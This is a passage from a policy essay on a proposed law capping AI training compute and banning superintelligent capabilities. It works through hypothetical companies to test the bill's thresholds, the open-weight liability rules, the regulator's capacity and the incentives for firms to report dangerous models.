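Company J's protein model beats every specialist at one task but can't write a computer program, so it is far from a superintelligence. Yet all four rules would have prohibited it if it had needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The combined clause, like the cap alone, can therefore prohibit models that aren't close to being superintelligent. A legislature could let the regulator license a narrow model to exceed the cap after examining its design and training data.

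Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar says his bill would also halt AI with the "capacity to develop biochemical weapons". A protein model might have that capacity without general intelligence.

AI research raises a different problem because "greatly accelerate" has no numerical threshold. Suppose a system's only skill is making training code run three times as fast. If waiting for training takes up 40 percent of a company's research time, the system cuts 100 days of work to about 73, so research goes roughly 36 percent faster. "Greatly accelerate" probably means more than that, but developers shouldn't have to guess. A statute could name a figure, such as a doubling of research speed on a standard set of projects.

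The combined clause is hardest to apply when a company publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Company K published the weights of a model that had completed 4 of the 40 projects. Company L then trained that model with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the resulting model completes 30. Company L must stop and report, even though its total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the original training, is under the cap.

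Whether Company K is responsible depends on how easy the modification was. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned capabilities but set no threshold for "easily". A drafter could set it at 1 percent of the original training compute, which is 7 × 10^22 FLOP for Company K's model and would cost about $49,000. Before publication, the regulator would train copies with up to that much compute and test them. Company L used 29 percent, so under this definition the modification wasn't easy and Company K isn't liable. If 5 × 10^22 FLOP had been enough to produce the banned capabilities, the regulator would have found out before anyone could download the model.

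That test still covers only the methods available on the day of publication. Two years later, somebody might get the same improvement from much less training, and Company K can't secure copies on thousands of other people's computers. The duty to stop depends on somebody controlling the model, so after publication it does little except prevent the original developer from making things worse. A legislature that worries about this should set a stricter test for publishing weights than for keeping a model on the developer's servers.

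### Objections to the combined clause

The clause is much longer than the one-sentence safe harbor, and lawyers could dispute each added condition. But most developers would need only a small part of it. A university group with a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP can check the lower limit with one multiplication, and its only other duty is to stop using a model that turns out to be dangerous. The complexity falls mainly on companies that can afford legal advice. The clause is harder on a small firm that builds on somebody else's model, because the firm has to obtain the compute figure and may be above the lower limit before doing any training of its own.

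**A capable regulator.** Between the limits, the clause works only if officials can judge a model's abilities, which is hard. METR worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, yet its estimate of the acceleration in AI R&D still ranged from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic, which had the right to redact private information, removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

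A regulator with legal powers could show confidential evidence to a judge. That would solve the redaction problem, but the evidence would still be hard to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities at all.

Another reason to use test scores is that it is easier to check whether one model completes 40 projects than to find out why a whole company has sped up. Officials could also work inside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others have proposed this, along with mandatory reports on how much research AI systems do and a power to halt high-stakes experiments, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

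If the regulator remains weak, it will rarely rebut the presumption, which then becomes nearly a safe harbor up to 10^25 FLOP. A legislature that doubts its regulator should therefore choose a lower cap. Outcome liability doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody still has to prove what the model can do.

Companies will keep training runs just below both 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A run of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $77,000, so if passing the lower limit meant paying for a $200,000 test, almost no company would exceed it by a small amount. The required testing should therefore increase with the size of the run. At $5 a project, testing a model just above the lower limit costs $200 in computation, and the expensive tests can start at 10^24 FLOP.

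Clustering below the lower limit is also less worrying, because models there have the largest margin and the regulator can lower the limit in response. The margin is small just below the cap, but everyone there is already subject to registration and testing.

**Punishment for candor.** The duty to report fails if reporting brings more punishment than hiding. Under outcome liability, Company E from the earlier example could expect to lose $2.8 billion overall if it finished its $2 billion model and hid it. If it reports without any protection, discovery is certain, and the expected sanction rises from $4.8 billion to $16 billion. With the protection in subsection (5), it loses only the model, so it does better by reporting.

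This doesn't work if the model is too valuable. If it were worth $5 billion, hiding it would leave the company $0.2 billion ahead. The state could pay the company to surrender the model, but that would reward people for building dangerous ones. More inspections would be better, since raising the chance of discovery from 30 to 32 percent is enough to make reporting worthwhile in this example.

Aviation has a similar rule. An American pilot who unintentionally breaks a flight rule can generally avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days to a program run by NASA, even if the aviation authority finds a violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

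Individual engineers, unlike companies, also have a constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish a man over an unregistered gun when registering it would have meant admitting a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registrations as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses, and the Court upheld the new law in 1971. Subsection (5)'s ban on using reports serves the same purpose.

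Company F understandably gets no such protection, because it set out to build the capability. But its managers have little reason to report a model that worked if they face 20 years in prison either way. American antitrust prosecutors offer immunity to the first company that promptly confesses to a price-fixing cartel, even though it broke the law on purpose. A superintelligence law could offer Company F's managers a shorter sentence if they hand over the model before anyone has used it to build another.
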